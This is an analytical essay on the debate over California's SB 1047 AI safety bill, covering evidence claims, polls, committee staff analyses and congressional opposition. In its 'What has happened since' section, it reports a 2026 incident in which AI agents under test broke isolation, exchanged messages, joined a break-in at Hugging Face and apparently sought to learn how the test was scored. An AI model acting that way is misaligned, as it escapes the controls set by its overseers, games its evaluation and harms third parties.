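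The Action Fund's letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee gave more support for its claims. It cited a financial regulator's warning about an AI-driven meltdown, a call by American and Chinese scientists for "red lines", and recent demonstrations of AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions with little supervision. It relied most on an open letter and a statement from METR.

The 2023 open letter is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gives no reasons and doesn't indicate when the danger might arrive. The Center for AI Safety had organised it, so the Action Fund was partly citing its own parent. The signatures still mattered because they included those of the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies the bill would have regulated.

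METR had run early safety tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It said that for systems more capable than GPT-4 and Claude, developers now needed to "check carefully", because it was "no longer obvious" that such systems couldn't cause catastrophic harm. This is a good argument for the testing the bill would have required, but it doesn't show that the next model would be dangerous.

Wiener went further in August, when he called the risks "well-documented" in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), his answer to criticism from Representative Zoe Lofgren. Of the letter's nine footnotes, four cite press articles, three cite documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and two cite federal guidance. None cites a peer-reviewed study. On biological weapons, Wiener quoted an unnamed tester who thought the models had become "quite good" within a year, and the MIT biologist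 Kevin Esvelt, who expected them to be able to create new pathogens soon. He cited no source specifically about attacks on the power grid. The documents showed that informed people took the dangers seriously and that companies were testing for them, but "well-documented" suggests stronger evidence than that.

Researchers had done some experiments by then. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest published a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in which teams posing as attackers drew up plans. All the teams had internet access, and some also had a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The same month, OpenAI reported a trial with 100 biology experts and students in which access to GPT-4 mildly improved the accuracy of their answers, but the improvement was too small to be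 conclusive.

These results did not contradict Kagan, because both studies used models that Kagan had conceded were not yet dangerous. They also did not support the prediction about the next generation. A consultant in 2024 could have said that experts considered the danger plausible, that the experiments so far had not found it, and that nobody had tested the models the bill would cover because nobody had built them.

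The opponents' claim was no better supported. Chamber of Progress had cited no source for its statement that fears of "machines run amok" had no basis in reality. Ruling out the danger also required much more evidence than saying, as the sponsors did, that it might arise.

### Promises, practice and cost

Encode Justice told the Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 promoted "best practices already in use by leading companies". The evidence for this was mostly the companies' own statements. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House to test models before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased parameters from theft. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also told the US Senate that OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it.

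These promises overlapped with the bill's testing and security rules. But the commitments Senate Judiciary's staff quoted included no shutdown capability, annual audit or penalties. They were also voluntary, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* pointed out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, also alleged that a company had not followed its own rules. He told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had given an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval. He supported the bill partly because he didn't trust OpenAI to follow its procedures when a lot of money was at stake. In its reported reply, OpenAI said that its policy protected employees who raised concerns, but did not address the incident.

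Kokotajlo's account helps the case for a law but weakens the claim that companies were already complying. Revanur's testimony in June has the same problem. She said that AI companies were racing ahead "without regard for the large-scale risks", and then that they had "already made similar commitments voluntarily". Both statements can be true if the companies had broken their promises or might break them later, but then the promises are poor evidence that compliance would cost little. Kagan argued more consistently that the law should bind all companies because voluntary commitments put careful ones at a disadvantage. That argument implies that being careful has a real cost.

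Wiener worded the claim more cautiously at the hearing, saying that the large laboratories "say that they are doing or intend to do" these things. He was less cautious about the burden, calling the bill's requirements "modest and straightforward" in his letter to Lofgren without estimating their cost. The best figure staff had was still the one Chris Painter of METR had given from memory in June, which covered only testing.

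Supporters also made some claims about wording that didn't match the bill's text at the time. In the spring, Encode Justice assured the Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 wouldn't burden smaller start-ups, because models of the size it covered would cost at least $100 million. The bill then had no cost threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024, however cheap it was. The $100 million figure was therefore a price forecast, and the bill would have reached smaller companies as prices fell. Legislators later added a cost threshold, which made the assurance largely true.

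Similarly, Wiener told Lofgren on 11 August that the bill was "clear" that developers needn't be able to shut down copies outside their possession. The July text, then current, was ambiguous on this point, and the Legislature fixed it later that month. In both cases, supporters described their intent for the bill rather than its wording at the time.

### What has happened since

The best later test of the biological claim is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues posted in February 2026. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave some of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the rest access to the internet only. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5 percent of the group with AI and 7 percent of the group without it completed the main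 set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This result counts against the idea that the models of mid-2025 would let an ordinary person make a biological weapon. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant amount. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists or the stronger models released since.

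Developers' assessments in 2026 are more alarming. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a "High" cybersecurity risk as a precaution, and in September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top level of its scale.

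These classifications fit what the sponsors predicted in 2024 better than Hong's trial does, especially on hacking. The two don't contradict each other, because the classifications concern what a capable group could do, whereas Hong and colleagues studied beginners. But the companies wrote the scales and applied them to their own products, so their assessments need outside checking as much as the 2024 letters did.

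The event most relevant to Chamber of Progress's claim happened in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

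The incident shows that developers can lose control of their systems, so "computer models spun out of control" are not pure fiction. But it was very different from the disasters in Kagan's testimony. The agents broke into a technology company and didn't cause mass casualties or take down a power grid. The incident doesn't show how likely a loss of control is to end in catastrophe.

It's also hard to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. The bill's main risk assessment came before release, and OpenAI was still testing these agents. The bill would have required OpenAI to be able to shut its models down, but by its own account, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and too late for a shutdown to stop it. The bill's safety planning and incident reporting requirements might have led OpenAI to monitor its tests more closely,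 or might only have added paperwork.

The rest of the later evidence has the same problem, because showing that a model is dangerous doesn't show that a particular law would have made it safer. To show that, we would need to know what developers would have done differently under SB 1047, and whether those changes would have stopped someone who got a model from a developer California couldn't regulate. A low risk wouldn't prove the bill useless either, since an easy precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely disaster.

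### Why the polls disagreed

Both sides also gave legislators opinion polls. The Action Fund commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). CalChamber promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision, which Rosenblatt (2024) describes in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran several more, beginning in July with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). It wrote the questions for the last one with Dean Ball, the Mercatus Center fellow who opposed the bill.

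| Fieldwork (2024) | Poll | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research, for the Action Fund | 800 likely voters | 77% | – |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 voters | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision, for CalChamber | 1,005 likely voters | 28% | 46% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely voters | 62% | 25% |

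In early August, two polls taken less than a week apart put support at 65 percent and 28 percent. Their margins of error were about 5 and 3 points, so chance can't explain the 37-point gap. The samples differed slightly, but the question wording is a much more likely cause.

CalChamber's pollster first told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. In the next question, the pollster told them that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave. The question didn't mention safety tests, catastrophes, the $100 million threshold or any argument for the bill. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring", while CalChamber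 told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill. The bill did contain a new state body and large penalties, but hardly any small start-ups could have faced those penalties.

The Action Fund's poll in May was also one-sided, but in the bill's favor. It described companies testing their most powerful systems and adding "reasonable safeguards" if those systems could help create biological weapons or shut down the power grid. It mentioned no costs or objections. The description was closer to the bill than CalChamber's, but few people would oppose reasonable safeguards against biological weapons if they weren't told of a drawback. The result then spread without the question's wording. Transformer, for example, wrote that polls suggested 77 percent of Californians supported the bill.

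AIPI's July question gave arguments from both sides, including the opponents' warnings about red tape and companies leaving, and 59 percent of respondents supported the bill. The same respondents were much less sure how their representatives should vote. Only 47 percent wanted a vote for the bill, and 38 percent were unsure. AIPI overstated such results in August, when it called them an "undeniable public mandate" in the press release for its *Poll*.

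The September poll is the most trustworthy, because a supporter and an opponent of SB 1047 agreed on the questions. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that the first question included the argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. Supporters led by 37 points on that question. Their lead fell to 26 points when respondents read a longer set of arguments, and to 15 when they also saw which politicians, newspapers and researchers were on each side. The bill stayed ahead, but a 22-point drop within one survey shows that opinions on it were not firmly held.

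The Legislature had already voted by September, so only the governor could still use that result. Legislators had only the earlier polls, which gave them little reason to fear voters either way. In AIPI's July survey, 47 percent said a representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote.

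## How did committee staff weigh the two sides?

Committee staff mostly checked claims about SB 1047's wording against the bill and judged claims about the danger of AI by who believed them. They did little to test predictions about costs and start-ups. The best evidence comes from two long analyses, one by Senate Judiciary staff for the hearing on 2 April 2024 and one by Assembly privacy committee staff for the hearing on 18 June. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists twelve analyses, from six committees and from the staff who summarise bills before floor votes.

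Staff wrote each document for a committee and its chair. Before publishing theirs, Senate staff had worked out a new definition of "artificial intelligence" with Wiener and other interested parties. In June, Wiener began his testimony by thanking the Assembly committee's staff and accepting their amendments. The Assembly analysis describes the bill "as proposed to be amended", so when those staff defended the bill, they were partly defending their own drafting. Neither document records private discussions, and a reason printed in an analysis may not be the one that persuaded staff.

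The table shows how staff handled the main claims they quoted. "Ignored" means that they printed a claim without replying to it.

| Claim | Source | Staff's response | Evidence staff gave | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears of runaway AI have "no basis in reality" | Chamber of Progress | Rejected in April | An open letter; statements by two leading researchers | None |
| Developers can't train a model until they have tested it, or test it until they have trained it | CalChamber's coalition | Rejected in April, accepted in June | April: the bill's wording. June: CalChamber's letter | Exemption abolished |
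| The definition of a covered model is unclear and will soon be out of date | CalChamber's coalition | Partly accepted in April | Their own reading of the bill | June: state agency may update computing thresholds from 2027 |
| The guidance developers must follow is too open-ended | CalChamber's coalition | Accepted in April | Their own reading of the bill | June: developers must "consider" guidance |
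| The shutdown rule is hard to interpret and hurts open source | CalChamber | Accepted in June | The bill's wording | Definition rewritten |
| The bill will conflict with federal standards | CalChamber's coalition | Rejected by implication in April | Biden's executive order; companies' promises to the White House | None |
| Start-ups will suffer | CalChamber | Rejected in June | The $100 million threshold; what developers say they already do | None |
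| Users, not developers, should answer for misuse | CalChamber | Deferred in June | None | None |
| Developers face criminal liability | CalChamber | Ignored in June | None | None |
| Outside audits are essential | Future of Life Institute | Accepted in April | The institute's letter | June: audits mandatory from 2028 |
| The $500 million threshold for harm is too high | Future of Life Institute | Ignored in April | None | June: mass casualties added as an alternative |

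### The catch-22

In March, CalChamber's coalition told Senate Judiciary that the "positive safety determination" would put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and stop them from training frontier models altogether. Developers would have to rule out hazardous capabilities before training a model, but couldn't test the model until they had trained it.

Senate staff checked this claim against the bill's text and rejected it. The bill required a developer to determine *whether* it could make the finding, and staff expected that most developers couldn't make it before training. Those developers could still train the model, but they would have to follow safeguards that the finding would have exempted them from.

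However, the rebuttal left out a rule that helped the coalition's case. Staff had noted in their own summary that a developer without a positive determination must not begin training if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The bill could therefore have stopped some training runs, and a developer would have had to judge that risk before the model existed. The coalition was wrong that nobody could train a frontier model, but staff would have found this narrower argument harder to dismiss.

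The correction didn't change how CalChamber described the bill. On 3 April, the day after the hearing, it told its readers that SB 1047 would require developers "to make a positive safety determination before initiating training". The line appeared in a short news item, so it may have been careless rather than deliberate.

CalChamber made the argument again in the Assembly. By June, the bill called the finding a "limited duty exemption", and CalChamber's new letter used that term but otherwise repeated the old paragraph almost word for word. But the bill now matched CalChamber's claim even less than before. A developer "may determine" whether a model qualified before training it, without any testing, if the developer expected the model to be no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities and to score lower on the relevant benchmarks. A developer that didn't claim the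 exemption before training could test the finished model and claim it then.

The Assembly committee's staff nevertheless wrote that CalChamber had explained why the bill put developers in "an impossible position". Later in the same document, they printed the wording that contradicts this, as deleted text. They relied on the Senate analysis for much of their background but didn't mention that Senate staff had rejected CalChamber's argument.

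Staff may have accepted only the sensible part of the complaint, that it's odd to ask for a judgement about a model that doesn't exist yet. They also had their own reason to abolish the exemption, because the bill was based on the assumption that very large models were inherently risky, and they thought it made "little sense" to excuse some of them entirely. CalChamber's argument supported abolishing the exemption, but that change made the bill stricter, since every developer of a covered model then had to follow the safety rules. A count of accepted claims would therefore exaggerate CalChamber's influence.

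The June amendments also deleted the ban on starting a risky training run. That change probably helped developers more than the acceptance of the catch-22 argument did, but staff didn't discuss it in their comments.

### Was the danger real?

Senate staff wrote that Chamber of Progress's "no basis in reality" claim stood "in direct contrast" to public statements by industry leaders and leading academics. They quoted the 2023 statement on extinction, and then Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Hinton called the risks "very real", and Bengio wrote that sufficiently capable AI systems could pose "meaningful risks" to public safety. Both men were endorsing SB 1047 in the quoted passages.

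This was a reasonable reply to a sweeping claim, since some of the people warning of extinction ran companies that the bill would regulate. But their warnings couldn't show how likely the danger was. Staff of both committees left out that January's RAND and OpenAI experiments on biological attacks, so a member who read only the analyses wouldn't have known that researchers had tried to measure the risk.

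Staff also paid little attention to where the extinction statement came from. They told readers that the Center for AI Safety had released it, and later that the center co-sponsored the bill, but they didn't connect the two facts.

The Assembly committee's staff reused most of this material in June, but opened with a new letter from current and former employees of AI companies, which warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". A page later, the staff used the same words themselves to describe what the bill would guard against.

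Committee staff were more careful when they had to decide which models the bill should cover. They wrote that it was "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. They thought that models ten times larger might be harmless and that smaller ones might one day be dangerous. They cited no source for these judgements, but responded sensibly to their uncertainty by letting a state agency adjust the computing thresholds as evidence came in. Hinton's and Bengio's opinions could support having a bill, but staff couldn't use them to decide where to set a threshold.

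### Changes to the wording

In the June analysis, staff explained ten substantive amendments and quoted CalChamber's complaints in support of two of them, the end of the exemption and the new shutdown definition. They found most of the other problems by reading the bill closely themselves, and fixing these usually made it stricter:

- The bill exempted "derivative models" from most duties without saying that somebody else had to own or run them. A developer could have copied its own model onto another machine and claimed that the copy was exempt.
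- Harm counted only if it would have been significantly harder to cause without the model. Staff imagined a robot on a stabbing spree, whose maker might escape the bill because he "could just as easily have picked up a knife". They replaced this test with an exception for publicly accessible information, and admitted that the new exception was imperfect because another AI might have produced the information.
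- The definition of a developer excluded "a computing cluster". Staff asked whether OpenAI could avoid the bill by buying one.

Staff could also misread the text. The 5 June version required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly committee's staff looked up the verb in Merriam-Webster, which defines it as keeping oneself from doing something, and concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to "try their best". The definition doesn't support that, because a company that releases a model hasn't kept itself from releasing it. Senate staff had read a similar rule in April as a plain prohibition. The mistake had little effect, because the amendment only replaced "refrain" with a clearer ban.

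Industry's best-founded complaint about wording concerned "covered guidance", which the bill required developers to follow. The term included federal and state guidance, industry best practices and the standards of unnamed organisations. The coalition argued that nobody could tell what this would include. Senate staff explained that Wiener had deliberately left the definition open because the field was changing, but agreed that the language was "arguably overly vague". They also worried that the bill used "reasonable" so often that people would struggle to interpret it. Wiener promised to work on both problems.

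The June amendments replaced the duty to implement all covered guidance with a duty to consider guidance from the state, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other reputable organisations. Though this was a real concession, the Assembly committee's staff didn't explain it in their comments either. Readers had to find it in about 15 pages of marked-up bill text. It is harder to find in plain-text copies of the analysis, which lose the strike-through and run deleted words into new ones, as in "Covered guidancemodel".

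Nobody in industry had asked for mandatory audits, but the Future of Life Institute argued in its letter to Senate Judiciary that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". Senate staff agreed that outside audits "may be critical" because overseeing such complex technology would take so much expertise. The Assembly committee's staff then made audits compulsory from 2028, without giving their own reason or estimating the cost.

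Their wording would have required a developer to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. In the same document, staff assured members that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". That was literally true because the auditors would be private, but a company without a certificate couldn't lawfully have released its model, which is close to what critics of licensing object to. The final bill replaced the certificate with annual audits.

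The institute didn't get everything it wanted. It asked legislators to drop the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and for crimes by autonomous AI, and to limit private donations to CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. The June amendments kept the threshold but added mass casualties as an alternative to it, and the bill still allowed donations.

Staff of both committees criticized Wiener's drafting but didn't dispute any factual claim by the bill's sponsors. For example, Senate staff printed Encode Justice's assurance about small start-ups without comment, although the bill's text didn't yet support it. Staff were more willing to challenge opponents by name.

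### Claims that staff left unanswered

CalChamber warned the Assembly committee of "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability". The committee's staff printed the warning near the end of their analysis and didn't respond to it. In their summary, they described the annual certificate developers would have to submit, but didn't mention that an officer would sign it "under penalty of perjury", a phrase that appears only in the marked-up bill text.

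This was an odd omission. Staff had promised to "set the record straight" and addressed licensing, start-up costs and kill switches. The jail claim was easier to check than any of these, because it depended only on the bill's text and the definition of perjury. Staff could have told members in a few sentences which part of the claim was right.

The division of work between committees may explain the silence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, said at the hearing that her committee was leaving liability to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, where the bill was going next. Her staff also listed the enforcement rules among the matters that Wiener had agreed to rework with the Judiciary Committee. They quoted CalChamber's argument that users should answer for misuse and fixed the shutdown definition it was attached to, but likewise left liability for later.

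BillSponsor dates the Assembly Judiciary Committee's own analysis to 1 July, the day before its hearing. The perjury clause stayed in the bill until August, whatever the committee's staff advised about it.

Staff also did little to test economic predictions. In April, Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies because it treated new models more strictly than models derived from existing ones. Senate staff replied by quoting Wiener's statement that most AI start-ups would have "zero new duties". In June, the Assembly committee's staff printed the same passage without a reply. The passage was out of date by then, because their own amendments made developers responsible for derivatives too.

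### What the footnotes show

Senate staff used 13 footnotes. One corrects a drafting error, and five support the discussion of how to define AI. The other seven lead to:

- the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights;
- the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training;
- the extinction statement;
- a report by a think tank, the Center for a New American Security;
- a White House fact sheet on companies' voluntary promises;
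- Sam Altman's written testimony to the US Senate;
- a *Washington Post* article on universities' lack of computing power.

Staff quoted Fei-Fei Li, who warned in the article that public research was falling behind industry, to explain why California might want CalCompute. Four months later, she became one of the bill's best-known critics.

The Assembly committee staff's analysis has ten footnotes. Six support background material, most of which staff copied from the Senate analysis. The other four cite sources on the computing thresholds, and staff based their own technical judgements on these sources.

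| Source | What staff used it for | How reliable was it? |
|---|---|---|
| A blog post by Factorial Funds, an investment firm | Current models used about a tenth of the computing in the bill's threshold | Plausible, but staff didn't discuss where the estimate came from |
| A website on the EU AI Act | The EU had set a "comparable" threshold | The figure was right, but it was ten times lower than California's |
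| A Twitter post with leaked details of GPT-4 | The amount of text used to train GPT-4 | Unconfirmed, as staff warned |
| OpenAI's guide to fine-tuning | How few examples start to change a model's behaviour | Good, since OpenAI was describing its own product |

Staff used the leaked post only to show that the fine-tuning threshold was far from the point at which behaviour starts to change. That gap was so large that their argument would hold even if the leak were badly wrong. The word "comparable" was more misleading, because by staff's own figures the EU's threshold was about the size of the largest existing models, while California's would have covered none of them.

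Neither committee's staff cited an experiment on AI risk, an estimate of compliance costs or a study of whether regulation makes companies move.

For the fine-tuning calculation, staff took a technical question, found some numbers and worked out a rough answer. This also doesn't fit a simple division between reading the text and trusting authority. At the June hearing, a legislator asked METR what its tests involved, and staff could have asked the same question to make a rough estimate of costs.

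### What legislators asked

Members of the Assembly privacy committee had very little time to review the rewritten bill. BillSponsor dates the analysis to 17 June, one day before the hearing. According to the CalMatters transcript, Vice Chair Joe Patterson had seen people outside his office that day trying to work out what the amendments did. He praised the analysis but said he hadn't had time to hear from everyone affected. CalChamber's Ronak Daylami said her organisation was still reviewing the changes. Bauer-Kahan apologised for the short timeline and said her staff had been "sending emails long into the night".

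Wiener told members that he had published an outline of the bill in September 2023, under a different number, and had received little feedback. The "heavy feedback" began only about two months before the June hearing, after Senate Judiciary's staff had finished their analysis.

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were better known. Wiener compared AI with data privacy and social media, where he said lawmakers had waited until the damage was done. His comparison was an argument for acting early but offered no evidence about AI. Irwin, who had worked on cybersecurity, also doubted that the state could hire enough experts for the new Frontier Model Division. Wiener conceded that governments struggle to hire such experts and would have to pay higher salaries. Irwin suggested narrowing the division's duties, and in August the Legislature dropped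 the division altogether.

Josh Hoover asked the opponents what a better balance would look like. The weather-forecasting scientist answered that the state should rely on laws against cybercrime, fraud and impersonation. Neither opposition witness proposed an amendment in reply.

Wiener said that the bill's liability was "dramatically narrower" than what developers already faced under ordinary injury law. Patterson asked whether the bill would therefore stop other lawsuits, and Wiener said no. The bill would have added a new kind of lawsuit without protecting developers from the existing ones. The committee's staff had noted in their summary that the new duties came on top of existing law, but a member listening only to Wiener could easily have missed this.

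Wiener also claimed, as he would again in his July letter, that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe. The staff summary contradicted this, but nobody at the hearing corrected him.

Bauer-Kahan asked why companies that would have to comply with the EU AI Act were objecting to a less demanding bill in California. She said everyone believed the EU law would require licences for models this risky. The law requires developers of the largest models to assess risks and notify the European Commission, but not to obtain a licence. Daylami couldn't correct her because CalChamber hadn't yet compared the two laws. Daylami had only been told that SB 1047 went further in some respects.

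Bauer-Kahan then asked which enforceable federal rules the bill would contradict. Daylami named none and said CalChamber wanted to see what the federal government produced first. The reporting duty in President Biden's executive order, which her coalition had cited to Senate Judiciary in March, wouldn't have shown a conflict because it was largely compatible with SB 1047. The exchange tested the coalition's argument about inconsistent standards more directly than either analysis had.

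Wiener repeatedly called his bill "light touch". Bauer-Kahan preferred "reasonable". Her committee passed it 8–0.

Assembly Judiciary considered SB 1047 on 2 July, on an agenda with at least 15 items. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) records another senator thanking the committee's staff for working on his own bill "throughout the weekend". The committee approved SB 1047 by 9–1, and the one vote against it was the first in any committee. Assembly Appropriations approved it 11–3 in August.

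## Why did members of Congress and the governor side with the critics?

Members of Congress and Governor Newsom opposed SB 1047 mainly because they wanted stronger evidence of danger, and better safety tests, before California regulated frontier models. Committee staff in Sacramento had seen much the same evidence as a reason to act early. Some of the members' claims about the bill's text were wrong or out of date, but Newsom left most of those out of his veto message.

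Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She explained that she rarely commented on state bills and hadn't expected this one to move quickly. Wiener denied that it had moved quickly and said her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns.

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 if it reached him. The others, according to CCIA (2024), were Nanette Díaz Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. GovTech quotes their complaint that the bill offered "very little public safety benefit". An Assembly committee approved major amendments the same day, so part of their letter was already out of date. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, thanking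 Wiener for the amendments but still opposing the bill.

The letter to Rivas most fully explains how the members formed their view. Lofgren and Eshoo cited fifteen Science Committee hearings since 2019 that focused heavily on AI risks. They said their staff talked constantly with academics, civil-society groups, companies of all sizes, open-source developers, venture capital and federal agencies. They had also consulted the committee's Democratic staff, mainly scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts, who could offer more technical help than the five attorneys at Senate Judiciary. But the only hearing they cited individually took place in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and their list of contacts doesn't show who supplied which argument.

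### The members' arguments and Wiener's replies

**Safety standards are immature.** Lofgren argued that researchers hadn't yet developed the tests the bill depended on. She also claimed that it required companies to follow voluntary guidance, from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that "does not yet exist". The bill did require this until June, but the July text, which was current when she wrote, only required developers to consider such guidance.

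Wiener didn't point this out. He replied that NIST had just published a detailed draft on managing misuse, and that lawmakers who waited for complete clarity would never legislate. Later in August, Gandhi corrected the claim in *Setting the Record Straight* on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors. But Gandhi also said that NIST had released guidance in July, without mentioning that it was a draft.

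Lofgren's broader point still holds after the correction, because a developer can't be confident of meeting a duty to test if experts disagree about which tests work. Wiener answered that the largest companies had already promised to do such testing, but their promise doesn't make the tests reliable. Whether to legislate despite this uncertainty was a matter of judgement.

Lofgren and Eshoo gave weaker support for this argument in their letter to Rivas, writing that statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities in language models. They cited a paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argue that apparent sudden jumps in ability often come from how researchers score the tests. The paper doesn't show that abilities have stopped growing. If abilities grow more smoothly than people thought, dangerous ones should be easier to foresee.

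**The risks are hypothetical.** Lofgren saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She cited a paper in which Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research couldn't establish how much risk openly released models add. That conclusion doesn't justify assuming the danger is small. The RAND and OpenAI experiments on biological attacks would have supported her more directly, but she cited neither in her letters to Wiener and Rivas.

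Wiener had a good answer to the charge that he was ignoring present harms. California legislators usually write a separate bill for each problem, and he listed nine other bills on matters such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. About 30 AI bills were still moving through the Legislature. His answer didn't settle how likely a catastrophe was, and his own evidence on that was thin.

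As another way to prevent biological attacks, Lofgren and Eshoo proposed that the federal government control the physical tools needed to make a weapon. This could work whichever model an attacker used, but it wouldn't help against cyberattacks, and governments could do both.

Lofgren argued that the bill would hurt open source by making developers liable for other people's misuse and forcing them to add kill switches. Like Li, she didn't mention that misuse alone would not make a developer liable, and she presented the broader reading of the July shutdown rule as fact.

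Her best source was a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that had taken public comments on open models. The report recommended monitoring these models but not restricting them for now, which supported her doubts about the bill's effect on open release. But an agency needs information to monitor developers well, and SB 1047 would have required safety protocols and incident reports.

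In the letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo dropped the kill-switch argument and made a more defensible forecast, that the bill would encourage developers to keep their models closed. They also used the supporters' assurance that only a few large companies would have to comply as an argument against the bill, warning that those companies could then influence the rules to protect their own position.

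Lofgren and Eshoo argued to Rivas that California should defer to Congress on frontier AI because the national interest was so large, although they had defended the state's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption. Lofgren hadn't made this argument in her first letter, which asked the Legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. Gandhi added that Congress could override a state law whenever it passed its own. Congress's record was relevant to this dispute. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills* (2024) listed the AI bills before her committee on 11 September. They mostly concerned research, education and voluntary standards, and none would have given frontier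 developers duties like those in SB 1047.

After the governor vetoed SB 1047, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the members of Congress who had requested the veto to lead on a national law. MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that the group asked them to start with the parts of the bill they had praised, such as whistleblower protection.

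### A chain of citations

Lofgren wrote to Wiener the day after Fortune published Fei-Fei Li's op-ed against the bill. On 9 August, CalChamber (2024) presented the op-ed and the letter together. The same day, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) joined the opposition and repeated Lofgren's mistake about guidance, shortening her sentence so that, read literally, it meant NIST itself did "not yet exist".

Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, came out against SB 1047 on 16 August, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Her statement, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, cited Lofgren's letter, the House members' letter and Li's op-ed. On 21 August, OpenAI quoted Lofgren's warning about companies leaving California and cited the opposition of Pelosi and the other members. Lovely described this sequence at the time.

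Pelosi reported Li's warning that SB 1047 would have "significant unintended consequences" and stifle innovation. OpenAI's letter attributed almost the same words to Pelosi and the congressional delegation, so its readers wouldn't have known that the warning came from Li.

Trade groups then cited the politicians. NetChoice referred to the House members' letter in the first footnote of its veto request to Newsom, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and a statement by Khanna. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Khanna thought the bill would punish "individual entrepreneurs and small businesses", though very few of these could have trained a covered model.

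By late August, Newsom could have counted the famous scientist Li, eight members of Congress, former Speaker Pelosi and OpenAI against the bill, but they hadn't each checked its text separately. If Li had misread the shutdown rule, Pelosi would still have cited her, and OpenAI would still have cited Pelosi. Their endorsements are therefore almost no evidence that Li was right. A lawyer or engineer who read the July text independently and reached the same conclusion would have provided useful confirmation.

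Lofgren's letter may have been partly such a check, because she didn't cite Li and had her own technical staff. But Gandhi accused the House members of echoing industry talking points, and Lovely wrote that Andreessen Horowitz had encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill. Neither identified a particular conversation. Andreessen Horowitz had sent a letter five days before Lofgren's, and both mentioned Meta's decision to withhold a model from Europe. That decision was recent news, so the overlap doesn't show that she copied the firm.

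Supporters relied on famous names too. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told Newsom and legislative leaders in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that SB 1047 was "the bare minimum for effective regulation", on the same day that Lofgren wrote to Wiener. In a later reply to the House members, Gandhi cited Bengio and Hinton, along with the sponsors' one-sided poll showing 77 percent support.

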